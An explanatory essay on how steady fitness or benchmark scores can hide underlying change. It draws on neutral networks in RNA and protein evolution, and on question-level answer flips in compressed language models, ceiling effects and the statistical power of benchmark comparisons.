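# Deceptive flatness: whether steady fitness or benchmark scores can hide changes in capability

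## Fitness landscapes, neutral networks and the question they raise

Many different sets of genes can produce organisms that survive and reproduce equally well. A population can therefore keep changing genetically for a long time while its measured performance stays the same. Biologists have studied this kind of change since the 1960s, first in proteins and later in RNA. Similarly, two artificial neural networks with quite different internals can get the same score on the same test. Both cases raise the question of what can change while a score does not, and whether someone who sees only the score could tell.

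### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

A genotype is the heritable description of an organism or molecule, such as a DNA sequence. The phenotype is what the genotype produces, such as a folded molecule or a behaviour. A mutation is a change to the genotype. The simplest kind, a point mutation, swaps one letter of the sequence for another. Fitness in biology is the rate at which carriers of a genotype survive and reproduce in a given environment. In evolutionary computing, where programmers copy, alter and select candidate solutions to a problem, fitness is the score a candidate gets.

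A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and records which genotypes are one mutation apart. In a simple example, the genotypes are the eight three-letter sequences of As and Bs, and a mutation changes one letter. Each sequence has three neighbours, so the sequences fit on the corners of a cube with the mutations as its edges. Suppose that BBB has fitness 2, that AAA, AAB and ABB have fitness 1, and that the other four cannot survive.

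| Genotype | Fitness | Neighbours, with their fitness |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1 | AAB (1), ABA (0), BAA (0) |
| AAB | 1 | AAA (1), ABB (1), BAB (0) |
| ABB | 1 | AAB (1), ABA (0), BBB (2) |

A population of AAA cannot improve in one step. Its only harmless mutation leads to AAB, and a second mutation leads from there to ABB. Neither mutation changes fitness, but the best genotype is one mutation away from ABB. AAA, AAB and ABB form a neutral network, which is a set of genotypes of equal fitness or phenotype connected by single mutations. (Neutral networks are unrelated to neural networks.) Neutral drift is random movement among genotypes when selection favors none of them over the others. A plateau is any connected region over which a measured score stays the same.

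### Wright's hills and valleys

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape to evolutionary biology in a 1932 conference paper. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, reexamined that paper and found it more careful than the picture textbooks took from it. Wright calculated that even a low estimate of the number of genes in a species, and of the variants of each, gives more possible combinations than there are particles in the universe, so a real population only ever contains a tiny fraction of them. For small cases, Wright drew the combinations as the corners of polyhedra. The largest had 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Drawing it properly would take five dimensions, plus a sixth for fitness, and Wright estimated that a realistic case would need about 9,000 dimensions.

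Wright then drew a flat contour map with peaks and valleys anyway. Wright later said that a mentor had worried biologists would not follow the argument without pictures. The map makes evolution look like a problem of getting off hills. Selection takes a population up the nearest peak and keeps it there, because reaching a higher peak would mean crossing a valley and losing fitness. Wright called finding a way across "the problem of evolution", and proposed that populations could cross through chance changes in small, partly separate groups.

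Pigliucci objects that nobody can arrange genotypes on a plane so that each one is next to all its one-mutation neighbours, so the contour lines have no clear meaning. He credits a deeper objection to the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets. In the late 1990s Gavrilets applied percolation analysis, the branch of physics that studies when scattered points join into long connected paths, and showed that landscapes with many dimensions behave very differently from hills, so the problem of crossing valleys may disappear.

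A simple calculation makes this plausible. An RNA sequence of 100 letters has 300 one-letter neighbours, because each position can change to any of three other letters. To be on a true peak, the sequence must be fitter than all 300. Suppose, for illustration, that each neighbour independently has a 1% chance of being exactly as fit. Then only about 5% of sequences (0.99 to the power 300) would have no equally fit neighbour. Real neighbours are not independent, so this is not an estimate for real RNA, but it shows how a small chance of neutrality per neighbour can give most sequences at least one neutral step.

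The picture is also misleading about plateaus, which in a space of many dimensions are more like cobwebs stretched across a room than compact, uniform tabletops. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018) lists this wide spread among the properties shared by most neutral networks in the literature. For a common phenotype, two genotypes on the same network can be about as different from each other as two picked at random. Different places on such a plateau can have quite different surroundings, as AAA and ABB do in the table.

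### From protein space to RNA

In the 1960s it was far from obvious that real genotypes connect in this way. The biologist Frank Salisbury argued in 1969 that mutation had almost no chance of finding a working protein, because the possible amino-acid sequences vastly outnumber the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied with a word game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. On this view, proteins evolve in steps from one working sequence to the next, which is possible even if working sequences are a tiny share of all sequences, as long as enough of them are one change apart.

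Maynard Smith argued that working proteins form a connected network if fN is greater than 1, where N is the number of proteins that a single mutational step can reach from a given protein, and f is the fraction of those that work at least as well in some environment. The logic is roughly that of a chain reaction, which dies out unless each working protein leads on average to more than one other. Maynard Smith (1962) had already described the landscape that results when the chains die out, in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, as a sea with many small islands. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, of which the genetic code allows about 1,000 in one step, so f needs to exceed roughly one in a thousand.

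Maynard Smith did not measure fN but inferred that it must exceed 1 from the fact that evolution had happened. He admitted that he had published this conclusion "as a convinced Darwinist" when there was little evidence for it. His network is also broader than a neutral network because it can include steps that are improvements.

In 1968, the geneticist Motoo Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* gave separate evidence that a great many steps are level. It compared the same proteins across mammals and other animals. Each protein had changed slowly, but scaled up to the whole genome, the rate was so high that if selection had driven every replacement, it would have required more deaths and lost offspring than any mammal species could sustain. Kimura concluded that most of the mutations involved must be neutral or almost neutral.

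The theory implies that neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population, and without changing fitness. A neutral mutation's chance of eventually spreading through the whole population equals its starting frequency, which is 1/(2N) in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene. If each copy mutates at rate u, then 2Nu new mutations appear per generation, and multiplying the two gives u. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, points out that Wright already thought differences without adaptive value were widespread in nature, and that Kimura expanded on this.

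Biologists have argued about Kimura's theory ever since. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, judges that protein studies have clearly refuted one of its major claims, that most observable changes are neutral, but have also established beyond dispute that random drift matters. Estimates of the share of amino-acid substitutions that were adaptive range from nearly zero to roughly 90%, depending on species, genes and method. Neutral networks can exist even if most observable changes are not neutral. They need only enough neutral mutations to link up, which can be a small minority of all mutations.

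Nobody had yet seen what an actual neutral network looked like, and RNA turned out to be ideal for finding out. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, A, U, G and C. Because A pairs with U and G with C, the chain can serve as a template for copying, which makes it a genotype. The same pairing lets the chain fold back and stick to itself, and the fold affects what the molecule does, which makes it a phenotype as well. Researchers usually work with the secondary structure, or "shape", which is the list of which positions pair with which. A computer can calculate the shape with the lowest free energy from the sequence.

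Many sequences share a shape because a stem of paired letters can often hold together with C–G in place of G–C, and letters in unpaired loops can often change without altering the shape. Schuster and Fontana (1999), in *Chance and necessity in evolution*, give an upper bound of about 1.48 × n^(−3/2) × 1.85^n shapes for sequences of length n, against 4^n sequences. At length 100, that is fewer than 10^24 shapes for some 10^60 sequences. The folding is known for all 1.07 billion sequences of length 30 that use only G and C. They fold into just 218,820 shapes, and about a tenth of those shapes account for 93% of the sequences.

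Sharing a shape matters mainly because many of the sequences that share one are connected by single mutations. In 1994, *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, by Schuster, Fontana and colleagues, reported that extensive networks of this kind, called neutral networks, run throughout the space of sequences. To give some idea of how dense they are, Schuster and Fontana later sampled 2,199 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. They folded all the single mutants of these sequences, about half a million in total, and some 28% kept the cloverleaf. Each sequence has 228 single mutants, so on average about 64 of them keep its shape.

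Definitions of a neutral network vary slightly. The RNA researchers count two sequences as linked if they differ by one or two point mutations, which makes sense because turning a G–C pair into C–G takes two changes. Aguirre and colleagues include all the genotypes with a given phenotype, even if some are not connected to the others. The stricter definition given earlier is better for studying drift, because a population at a low mutation rate moves mostly one mutation at a time.

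In *Shaping Space*, Fontana and Schuster (1998) describe simulations that connect the RNA work to Kimura's theory. Populations of RNA sequences under selection for a target shape spread out over a neutral network, and neutral mutations became fixed at the rates the theory predicts. The simulations use computed folds, which are often wrong in detail for a particular molecule. Fontana and Schuster reply that the general pattern survives changes in the folding rules and energy values, which seems a fair answer for a statistical claim. A more serious limitation is that two molecules with the same shape may still differ in fitness in a given environment, so a neutral network of shapes is a fitness plateau only when selection depends on shape alone.

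### The question

Schuster and Fontana describe this as a game on two boards. The player can move only on the genotype board, and a hidden mechanism translates those moves into moves on the phenotype board, which determines the pay-off. A neutral move leaves the phenotype piece where it is but changes which squares it could reach next. "The potential for change", as they call it, therefore varies even while someone watching only the phenotype board may conclude that nothing is happening.

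In a biological version, two test tubes hold populations of RNA that fold into the same shape and copy themselves at the same rate. One population has drifted to a part of the network where a single mutation would give a shape that binds some new target, while the other is four mutations away from any such shape. Measuring the copying rate would not reveal this difference. Kimura proposed a similar idea about evolution on the largest scale. *Kimura’s Theory of Non-Adaptive Radiation and Peto’s Paradox* describes how neutral variants would accumulate while selection is relaxed, and how some would become useful once the population meets a new environment.

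In machine learning, an artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are comparable to the genotype. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare networks.

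As a hypothetical example, two language models each answer 80% of a mathematics benchmark correctly. A developer fine-tunes both on the same few hundred chemistry problems, and one becomes good at chemistry while the other hardly improves. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their benchmark scores. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks behave this way, particularly because ordinary training does not work by random mutation and selection.

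Deceptive flatness occurs when a measured score stays level while there is a change in what the system can do outside the test, or in what it could come to do after a few further changes. The phrase is not an established technical term. The score may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from a level score alone that the system has stayed the same. Not every plateau is deceptive, because a score may also stay level when nothing of interest has changed.

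### Two terms that sound similar

In genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution, a "deceptive" problem is one where fitness leads the search away from the best solution. For example, a string of ten letters, each A or B, might score one point per A, except that ten Bs score eleven. A search that changes one letter at a time and accepts only improvements will end at ten As unless it starts at ten Bs or one letter away. Each step it takes toward ten As raises the score but moves it further from the best string, whereas on a plateau the score stays the same and gives the search no direction.

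In deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change lowers the training loss. It is a "flat minimum" if small changes hardly raise the loss either. Researchers have long debated whether the flatness of the loss around a trained network predicts how well the network does on new examples of the same task. Deceptive flatness could occur in a flat minimum, because the weights can move around in it while the loss barely changes. But the flatness of the loss is not enough to determine whether any ability changes along the way.

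## What it means for a score to be flat

Two systems can get the same score for different reasons. They may behave identically on every input, or identically on the test but differently elsewhere. They may give different answers that happen to add up to the same total. Or one may be better, but by less than the measurement can detect. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, and each allows a different kind of change.

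### The same behaviour on every input

Suppose two programs sort lists of numbers from smallest to largest and always give the same output. In the first, a single word sets the direction, so changing that word makes the program sort from largest to smallest. In the second, the programmer wrote the direction into forty separate lines. Testing the programs on more lists will never reveal a difference between them, even though one edit can reverse the first program's sorting order but not the second's.

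A system's latent capabilities are abilities it already has but the current evaluation does not test. Systems that behave identically in every situation therefore have the same latent capabilities. They may still differ in latent potential, the abilities a system lacks but could gain through a few further changes.

The closest equivalent in biology is a synonymous mutation, which changes a gene but not the protein it makes. Such mutations are possible because most amino acids have several three-letter codes in DNA. Biologists usually treat them as neutral, but there are exceptions. *The Selective Advantage of Synonymous Codon Usage Bias in Salmonella* reports that when *Salmonella* strains with different DNA codes for the same protein competed, the choice of codes affected how well they did. Outside mathematics and computer code, it is hard to be sure that two things behave the same on every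 input.

### The same answers on the test

A weaker kind of sameness holds only under the conditions tested. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a group of genes, the lac operon, for digesting lactose. In a flask with only glucose, bacteria with and without these genes should grow about equally well. *The Selective Advantage of the lac Operon for Escherichia coli* reports that in mice, the advantage of these genes depends on the animals' diet and on which other microbes live in the gut. A glucose test would correctly show similar growth but miss the ability to digest lactose.

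A benchmark can miss differences in subjects it doesn't cover, as a mathematics test does with chemistry. It can also miss differences within its own subject. Two models that get full marks in primary-school arithmetic may differ widely in university mathematics. This is called a ceiling effect, and mistakes in the answer key can lower the ceiling. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%.

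Pass/fail scoring creates a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. If it has an independent 50% chance of getting each step right, it will pass about 0.1% of such tasks. Raising its reliability to 70% per step brings the pass rate to only 2.8%, and on a test of 20 tasks both versions will most likely score zero. At 90% per step, the pass rate reaches 35%. A developer who sees only the passes would conclude that the model didn't improve for a long time and then suddenly did. A network can make this kind of hidden progress during training.

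Multiple-choice tests have thresholds too, because a model gets no credit for the correct option until it gives that option the highest probability. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested models of very different sizes on 250 mathematics questions with four options each. Accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, while the loss, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1. This means the typical probability of the correct answer rose from roughly 4.5% to 12%. Marín concludes that the larger models became more confident in wrong answers. They may just have learned what form an answer should take, since even 12% is less than the 25% expected from a blind guess. The models were also old, and Marín ran the experiments in January 2024, so the results illustrate how a threshold works and not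 much more.

A benchmark may also have easy and hard questions but few in between. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a gap can hide an improvement. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and call the longest stretch without a question the maximum gap. If a model improves over a stretch no wider than the maximum gap, the whole improvement may fall between two questions. In that case, the model's chance of solving each test question is unchanged, so repeating the test would not reveal the improvement. If the stretch is wider than the maximum gap, it must contain at least one question, and enough repetitions will reveal the change.

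They then measured the gaps in 25 benchmarks. For most of these, 12 language models attempted each question up to 32 times. The researchers estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. Small tests had the widest gaps. AMC23, with 40 competition math problems, had a gap of 0.217, whereas a physics test with 1,299 questions had none above 0.035. But HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, still had a gap of 0.165.

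The theorem is correct but describes the worst case, in which a model improves at one level of difficulty and not at all just above or below it. This case is hard to reconcile with the method for estimating difficulty. If each model has a single ability number, any rise in that number improves its chances on every question, so no gap can hide the improvement completely. Real models are more complicated, but one that gets better at medium-difficulty problems will usually get a little better at slightly easier ones too. Missing subjects and ceilings are probably more serious problems than gaps in the middle of the difficulty scale.

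### Different answers with the same total

Fitness combines several things into one number. Suppose one bird has a 50% chance of surviving to breed and then raises four young on average, while another has an 80% chance and raises 2.5. Both leave two young on average, so their fitness is the same. If winters became so mild that every bird survived, the first would leave four and the second 2.5.

Benchmark accuracy is also a total, so a model that gets 50 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 50 others right that it used to get wrong, keeps the same score. The best evidence that this happens comes from compressed language models. Developers often make a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization and slightly changes all of the model's calculations. They usually justify it by showing that benchmark scores have hardly changed.

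Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared original and compressed models question by question. Six forms of quantization changed accuracy on seven tasks by at most 2%. But with all but the gentlest form, many answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them. The researchers also removed a model's last layers one at a time, which earlier work had found to leave benchmark accuracy intact. Accuracy changed little, but the number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. This is much like drift on a plateau, because each removal took the model further from the original while the score hardly changed.

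Dutta and colleagues attribute the near balance between gains and losses to the model being less sure of its wrong answers. For the largest Llama 2 model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the margin between the probabilities of the most probable option and the runner-up averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance mostly changes answers with a small margin, so wrong answers change more often. Under one form of quantization, 13.2% of this model's wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of its right ones. This difference roughly made up for the lower chance that a change is a gain, since any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only one time in three.

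If many flips occur where the model was close to guessing, a flip need not mean that the model has learned or forgotten anything. But the compressed models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations graded by the language model GPT-4. Although the test is small and the grading automated, the result suggests that some of the change affected tasks that the multiple-choice scores did not measure.

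*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, August 2026) found the same pattern across a much larger body of published results. It audits 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about 7%. The highest was 34%, on a 198-question test where the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed.

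As Singh points out, exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on small tests. If 68 answers flip, and each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses will balance exactly about 10% of the time. On a test of 10,000 questions with the same rate of flips, that chance falls to just over 1%. The extreme case also comes from the noisier part of the collection, which consists of 2023 models compressed by volunteers. Across all comparisons in that part, tied or not, the median share of changed questions was 13.7%, compared with 4.8% for more recent models that a single company compressed and tested.

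Some flips may also come from the testing procedure. When Singh varied only the test setup for one small model, 0.84 to 1.59 times as many questions flipped between right and wrong as when the model was compressed. One change to the rule for finding the final answer in the model's text raised its score on school mathematics problems from 23% to 57%, although the text stayed the same. The 1,707 comparisons avoid part of this problem because Singh included only questions that both models had received in the same wording. Even so, the 7% median doesn't mean that compression changed 7% of a model's abilities. Testing each original model twice would give a better idea of how many flips are noise.

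The balance can be even closer between two compressed versions of the same model. Singh compressed a model with 7 billion weights by two common methods and gave both versions 1,000 school mathematics problems. Averaged over five runs, their accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons.

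Flips are easy to count if you have the results for each question. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with those results for the relevant tasks.

### Differences too small to measure

Sometimes one system is better at what the test measures, but only slightly. In biology, a difference may be too small for natural selection to act on or too small for an experimenter to detect, and these two limits are separate.

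Biologists express a difference in fitness as a selection coefficient, s. A mutant with s = 0.01 is 1% fitter than the original, and one with s = −0.01 is 1% less fit. Chance always affects which individuals leave offspring, and it matters more in a small population. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, argued that many mutations have effects so small that both chance and selection determine their fate. Biologists call these mutations nearly neutral.

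*The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) explains the usual rule that a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when the absolute value of s is less than 1/N. Here N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would be as strong as in the real one. It is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals. The boundary is gradual, and according to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection dominates when N × s is far above 10, chance dominates when it is far below 1, and both matter in between.

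Kimura's formula gives a new mutation's chance of spreading through the whole population, relative to that of a strictly neutral mutation, as S/(1 − e^(−S)), where S = 4Ns. A harmful mutation with Ns = −0.1 is 81% as likely to spread as a neutral one, so selection hardly reduces its chances. At Ns = −1 the figure is about 7%, and at Ns = −10 it is practically zero.

The same mutation can therefore be neutral in one species and not in another. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* gives effective population sizes of 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees and 450,000 to 810,000 for house mice. At the human figure of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 is almost neutral, with 81% of a neutral mutation's chance of spreading. In mice, its chance is less than a millionth of a neutral mutation's.

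To measure fitness in the laboratory, researchers usually mix a strain of bacteria with a reference strain they can distinguish from it, often by colour. They let the two grow together, typically for a day, and measure how the proportions change. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* calls this the gold standard. Suppose a mutant with s = 0.001 starts as exactly half of the mixture. After ten generations, it will make up 50.25%. If the researchers estimate its share by counting 400 colonies, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 2.5 percentage points, ten times the change they are looking for. Counting a million cells would reduce the error to 0.05 points.

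*Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* (Torrillo, Lieberman and Cooper, 2024) puts the limit of experimental methods at about s = 0.001. Gallet, Cooper and colleagues (2012) reached a precision of 0.0002 for three mutations in *E. coli* by using large populations, many repetitions and a machine that counts cells by their fluorescence. Even under tightly controlled conditions, their measurements varied more than chance sampling of the bacteria could explain, so counting more cells would not improve the precision indefinitely.

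| What limits detection | Smallest difference in fitness, roughly |
|---|---|
| Laboratory methods, according to Torrillo and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 |
| The method of Gallet and colleagues | 1 in 5,000 |
| Selection in humans, if N is 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Selection in house mice, if N is 450,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Selection in a bacterial species, if N is a billion | 1 in a billion |

A population of a billion is near the top of the worldwide estimates that Torrillo and colleagues cite for bacterial species, though they also cite 100 billion for a common species within one person's gut. At a billion, even the best assay would miss fitness differences up to 200,000 times larger than the smallest that selection can act on. A fitness landscape can therefore look flat in an experiment even when selection can act on its slopes, and what looks like neutral drift may be a slow climb. But a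 mutant with an advantage of one in a million takes about nine million generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%, so advantages this small make little difference in a laboratory experiment lasting a few thousand generations.

Some experimenters define neutrality with a tolerance. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* analyses data in which a sequence counts as neutral if its fitness is within a set amount of the best sequence's. Such a tolerance needs a fixed reference point. If each step on a path could lower fitness by up to 1% from the step before, twenty "neutral" steps could together lower it by 18%.

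Counting error limits benchmarks in the same way. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 1,000 questions at 80% correct, this is about 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, each tested on its own 1,000 questions, it is about 1.8 points. Their scores must therefore differ by about 3.5 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. A developer could improve a model by one point three times and still not have a significant difference from the first version.

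Giving both models the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because questions that both get right or both get wrong then add nothing to it. The error depends on the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If that share is 10%, the standard error of the difference between two nearly equal models falls to about one point, and the difference needs to be only about two points to be detectable.

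Failing to find a difference is still not evidence that there is none, since a short enough test will never find one. Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance, such as two points either way, and calling two models equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. At the median rate of disagreement in the audit, a test needs about 1,855 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models are equivalent. With a margin of one point, it needs about 7,420.

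None of the 16 published claims had set a margin beforehand, but ten of the 11 that gave enough detail for Singh to assess had used enough questions for a margin of two points. The 1,707 individual comparisons did much worse, partly because many used small tests. Among the comparisons with older models, which volunteers had compressed, only 5% met the standard for equivalence within two points and 27% showed a significant difference. The other 69% did neither, and for the more recent models that figure was 78%. The results of most of these comparisons were consistent with both no change in accuracy and a change of more than two points.

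## What neutral change can alter, and when it alters nothing

Even when a score really is level, a system's latent capabilities or latent potential may have changed. New test conditions are enough to reveal a latent capability, but latent potential shows only when the system itself changes.

### Latent capability and latent potential

Cells can break down glucose through two pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, notes that each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects differ. Suppose two strains of a microbe grow equally well while glycolysis works, but only one can fall back on the other pathway. If an experimenter blocks glycolysis, that strain keeps growing and the other stops. Neither strain has mutated, so the difference in capability was already present, but latent, when they grew equally well.

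*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) gives a good example of latent potential. When a new environment favours a phenotype that nobody in the population has, the paper calls an individual "adaptable" if a single mutation would produce that phenotype. An adaptable individual has the same phenotype as the others, so it does just as badly in the new environment until it has an offspring with that mutation.

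RNA also provides a hard case. The folding studies described earlier give each sequence one shape, the most stable one, but real molecules switch between several. *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023) therefore gives each sequence a set of shapes, with probabilities that depend on each shape's stability. Suppose a molecule has only two shapes, and the less stable one binds a new target. If the shapes differ in energy by 2 kilocalories per mole, the molecule spends about 4% of its time in the binding shape at body temperature. A mutation that shifts the energy difference by 3 kilocalories per mole in favor of the binding shape would raise this to 84%.

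Before the mutation, the molecule already has a little ability to bind the target, which a sensitive enough test would detect, and the potential for a lot more. Whether it counts as having the ability depends on how much binding is required. Similarly, whether a language model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries has that ability depends on the success rate required. The only way to get a clear answer is to set the required level in advance.

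### What differs from place to place on a neutral network

The members of a neutral network share a phenotype, but they can differ in mutational robustness, the share of their single mutants that keep that phenotype. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), examined a network small enough to list completely, made up of 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 letters that all fold into the same small shape. Each sequence has 54 single mutants. On average 12.0 of these keep the shape, but the number ranges from 1 to 24, so robustness varies from 2% to 44%.

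Sequences in the network also differ in which new phenotypes their remaining mutants have. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, computed 100 sequences for each of 25,000 RNA shapes and listed the new shapes one mutation away from each sequence. With duplicates removed, the combined list for a shape would be 1% as long as the 100 separate lists added together if every sequence had the same new shapes around it, and 100% as long if the lists didn't overlap. The median was 60%, so most of what a sequence can turn into depends on where it is in the network.

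These surroundings can change quickly. Draghi and colleagues estimated that for RNA sequences of 40 letters, a single neutral mutation replaces about 30% of the shapes one mutation away. If each further neutral mutation replaced another 30% at random, 17% of the original shapes would remain after five mutations, and 3% after ten.

### Long waits and sudden improvements

Huynen, Stadler and Fontana simulated RNA populations on such a network in *Smoothness within ruggedness* (1996). The populations split into groups that drifted apart, so one population could search several regions at once. The simulations also had two critical mutation rates. Between them, a population could not keep any particular sequence, but it kept its shape because selection still removed molecules that folded wrongly. It could therefore wander over vast areas of sequence space, which made its eventual success depend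 much less on where it had started. Above the higher rate, the population lost its shape too.

In Fontana and Schuster's 1998 simulations, RNA molecules copied themselves faster the closer their shape was to a target, the cloverleaf of transfer RNA. Someone watching only fitness would have seen long level periods followed by jumps, but the sequences kept changing during the level periods. Most of the jumps came with a wholesale rearrangement of the shape, such as one strand of a stem sliding along the other so that every pair in the stem changes at once. Few sequences can do this with one mutation, because the letters must already suit both the old pairing and the new one. Drift can produce such a sequence without changing the current shape.

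When fitness stays level and then jumps, drift may have made the jump possible, or the population may have stayed in place until one very rare mutation occurred. To tell these apart, we need to check whether the improvement was already one mutation away when the plateau began. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea report in *Evolvability, Neutrality and Search Difficulty* that Adrian Thompson did this with electronic circuits he evolved to recognise speech. He tried every possible single mutation of genotypes from the start of a plateau, and none increased fitness, so that search could not have improved without drifting first.

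### Large populations drift toward robust genotypes

Van Nimwegen and colleagues showed that a large population drifting over a neutral network gathers where the connections are densest, even though all members of the network are equally fit. This happens because a genotype with many neutral neighbours loses fewer of its offspring to harmful mutations and receives more mutants from the genotypes around it.

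To calculate the result, they write the network as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per genotype. An entry is 1 if two genotypes are one mutation apart and 0 otherwise. Let P(s) be the share of the population at genotype s once the shares have settled down, counting only individuals on the network, and let d be the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. Then for every genotype

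d × P(s) = the sum of P(t) over all neutral neighbours t of s.

Multiplying the list of shares by the matrix gives the same list scaled by d, so the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and d is its eigenvalue. A matrix can have many eigenvalues, but for a connected network only the largest has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive. Shares of a population must be positive, so d is the largest eigenvalue. It depends only on how the network is connected, not on the mutation rate or on how unfit the genotypes outside the network are, provided they are much less fit than those inside it.

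For example, suppose the sequence AAAA and its four one-letter mutants, BAAA, ABAA, AABA and AAAB, are equally fit, and every other sequence of As and Bs dies. AAAA is then a hub with four spokes. Each spoke's only neutral neighbour is the hub, because any two spokes differ in two letters.

| | Neutral neighbours | Share of a single walker's time | Share of a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
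| Each spoke | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Average number of neutral neighbours | | 1.6 | 2 |

The shares in the last column satisfy the equation with d = 2. For the hub, 2 × 1/3 equals the four spokes' combined 4/6, and for a spoke, 2 × 1/6 equals the hub's 1/3. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is therefore 2.

The single walker picks one of the four possible mutations at random and takes the step only if it stays on the network. This walker spends equal time everywhere and averages 1.6 neutral neighbours. A small population behaves in the same way. If mutants are so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears, the whole population has the same genotype at almost any moment and moves as a unit. (The rule for trying a step matters. A walker that always takes one of the available neutral steps would spend half its time at the hub and average 2.5.)

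Whether a population counts as large depends on the number of mutants per generation, which is the population size times the mutation rate per individual. In simulations on the network of 51,028 sequences, van Nimwegen and colleagues found that when this number was below 1, populations averaged 12.0 neutral neighbours, the same as the network's plain average. When it was above about 500, their average was 31% higher, at 15.7, which is the network's largest eigenvalue. The starting sequence did not affect the result. Populations of 10,000 became more robust if they began at a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours and less robust if they began at one with 24, although a correctly folded molecule copied itself at the same rate throughout. The 2007 paper *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* later applied the theory to laboratory populations of an enzyme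 and estimated that 35% of single mutants would still work in a small population and 51% in a large one.

The average fitness of the whole population does reflect this change, because it includes the misfolded mutants, and a more robust population has fewer of them. If half of all copies carry a mutation, van Nimwegen and colleagues' equation gives an average fitness that is 61% of a correctly folded molecule's with 12.0 neutral neighbours and 65% with 15.7. If only one copy in a hundred does, the figures are 99.2% and 99.3%, which would be hard to tell apart in a laboratory.

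### Does robustness help or hinder new abilities?

Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful new variants, though many studies count all new variants, useful or not. It seems to conflict with robustness. In the example above, the hub is the most robust genotype because all its mutants are as fit as it is, but this also means it cannot produce anything new in one step. But without some robustness there would be no neutral network, and a population could not reach the genotypes that can produce different new variants.

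Wagner resolves this by distinguishing the robustness of a sequence from the robustness of a shape. A sequence's robustness is its number of neutral neighbours, and its evolvability is the number of different new shapes among its mutants. A shape's robustness is the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into it, and its evolvability is the number of different shapes that are one mutation away from any of them. The correlation between robustness and evolvability was −0.64 across 75,000 sequences, but +0.55 across 25,000 shapes. A sequence has a fixed number of possible single mutants, so the more of them are neutral, the fewer can have new shapes. But a more robust shape usually has a larger network of sequences, and because different parts of that network are one mutation away from different shapes, the whole network can reach more of them.

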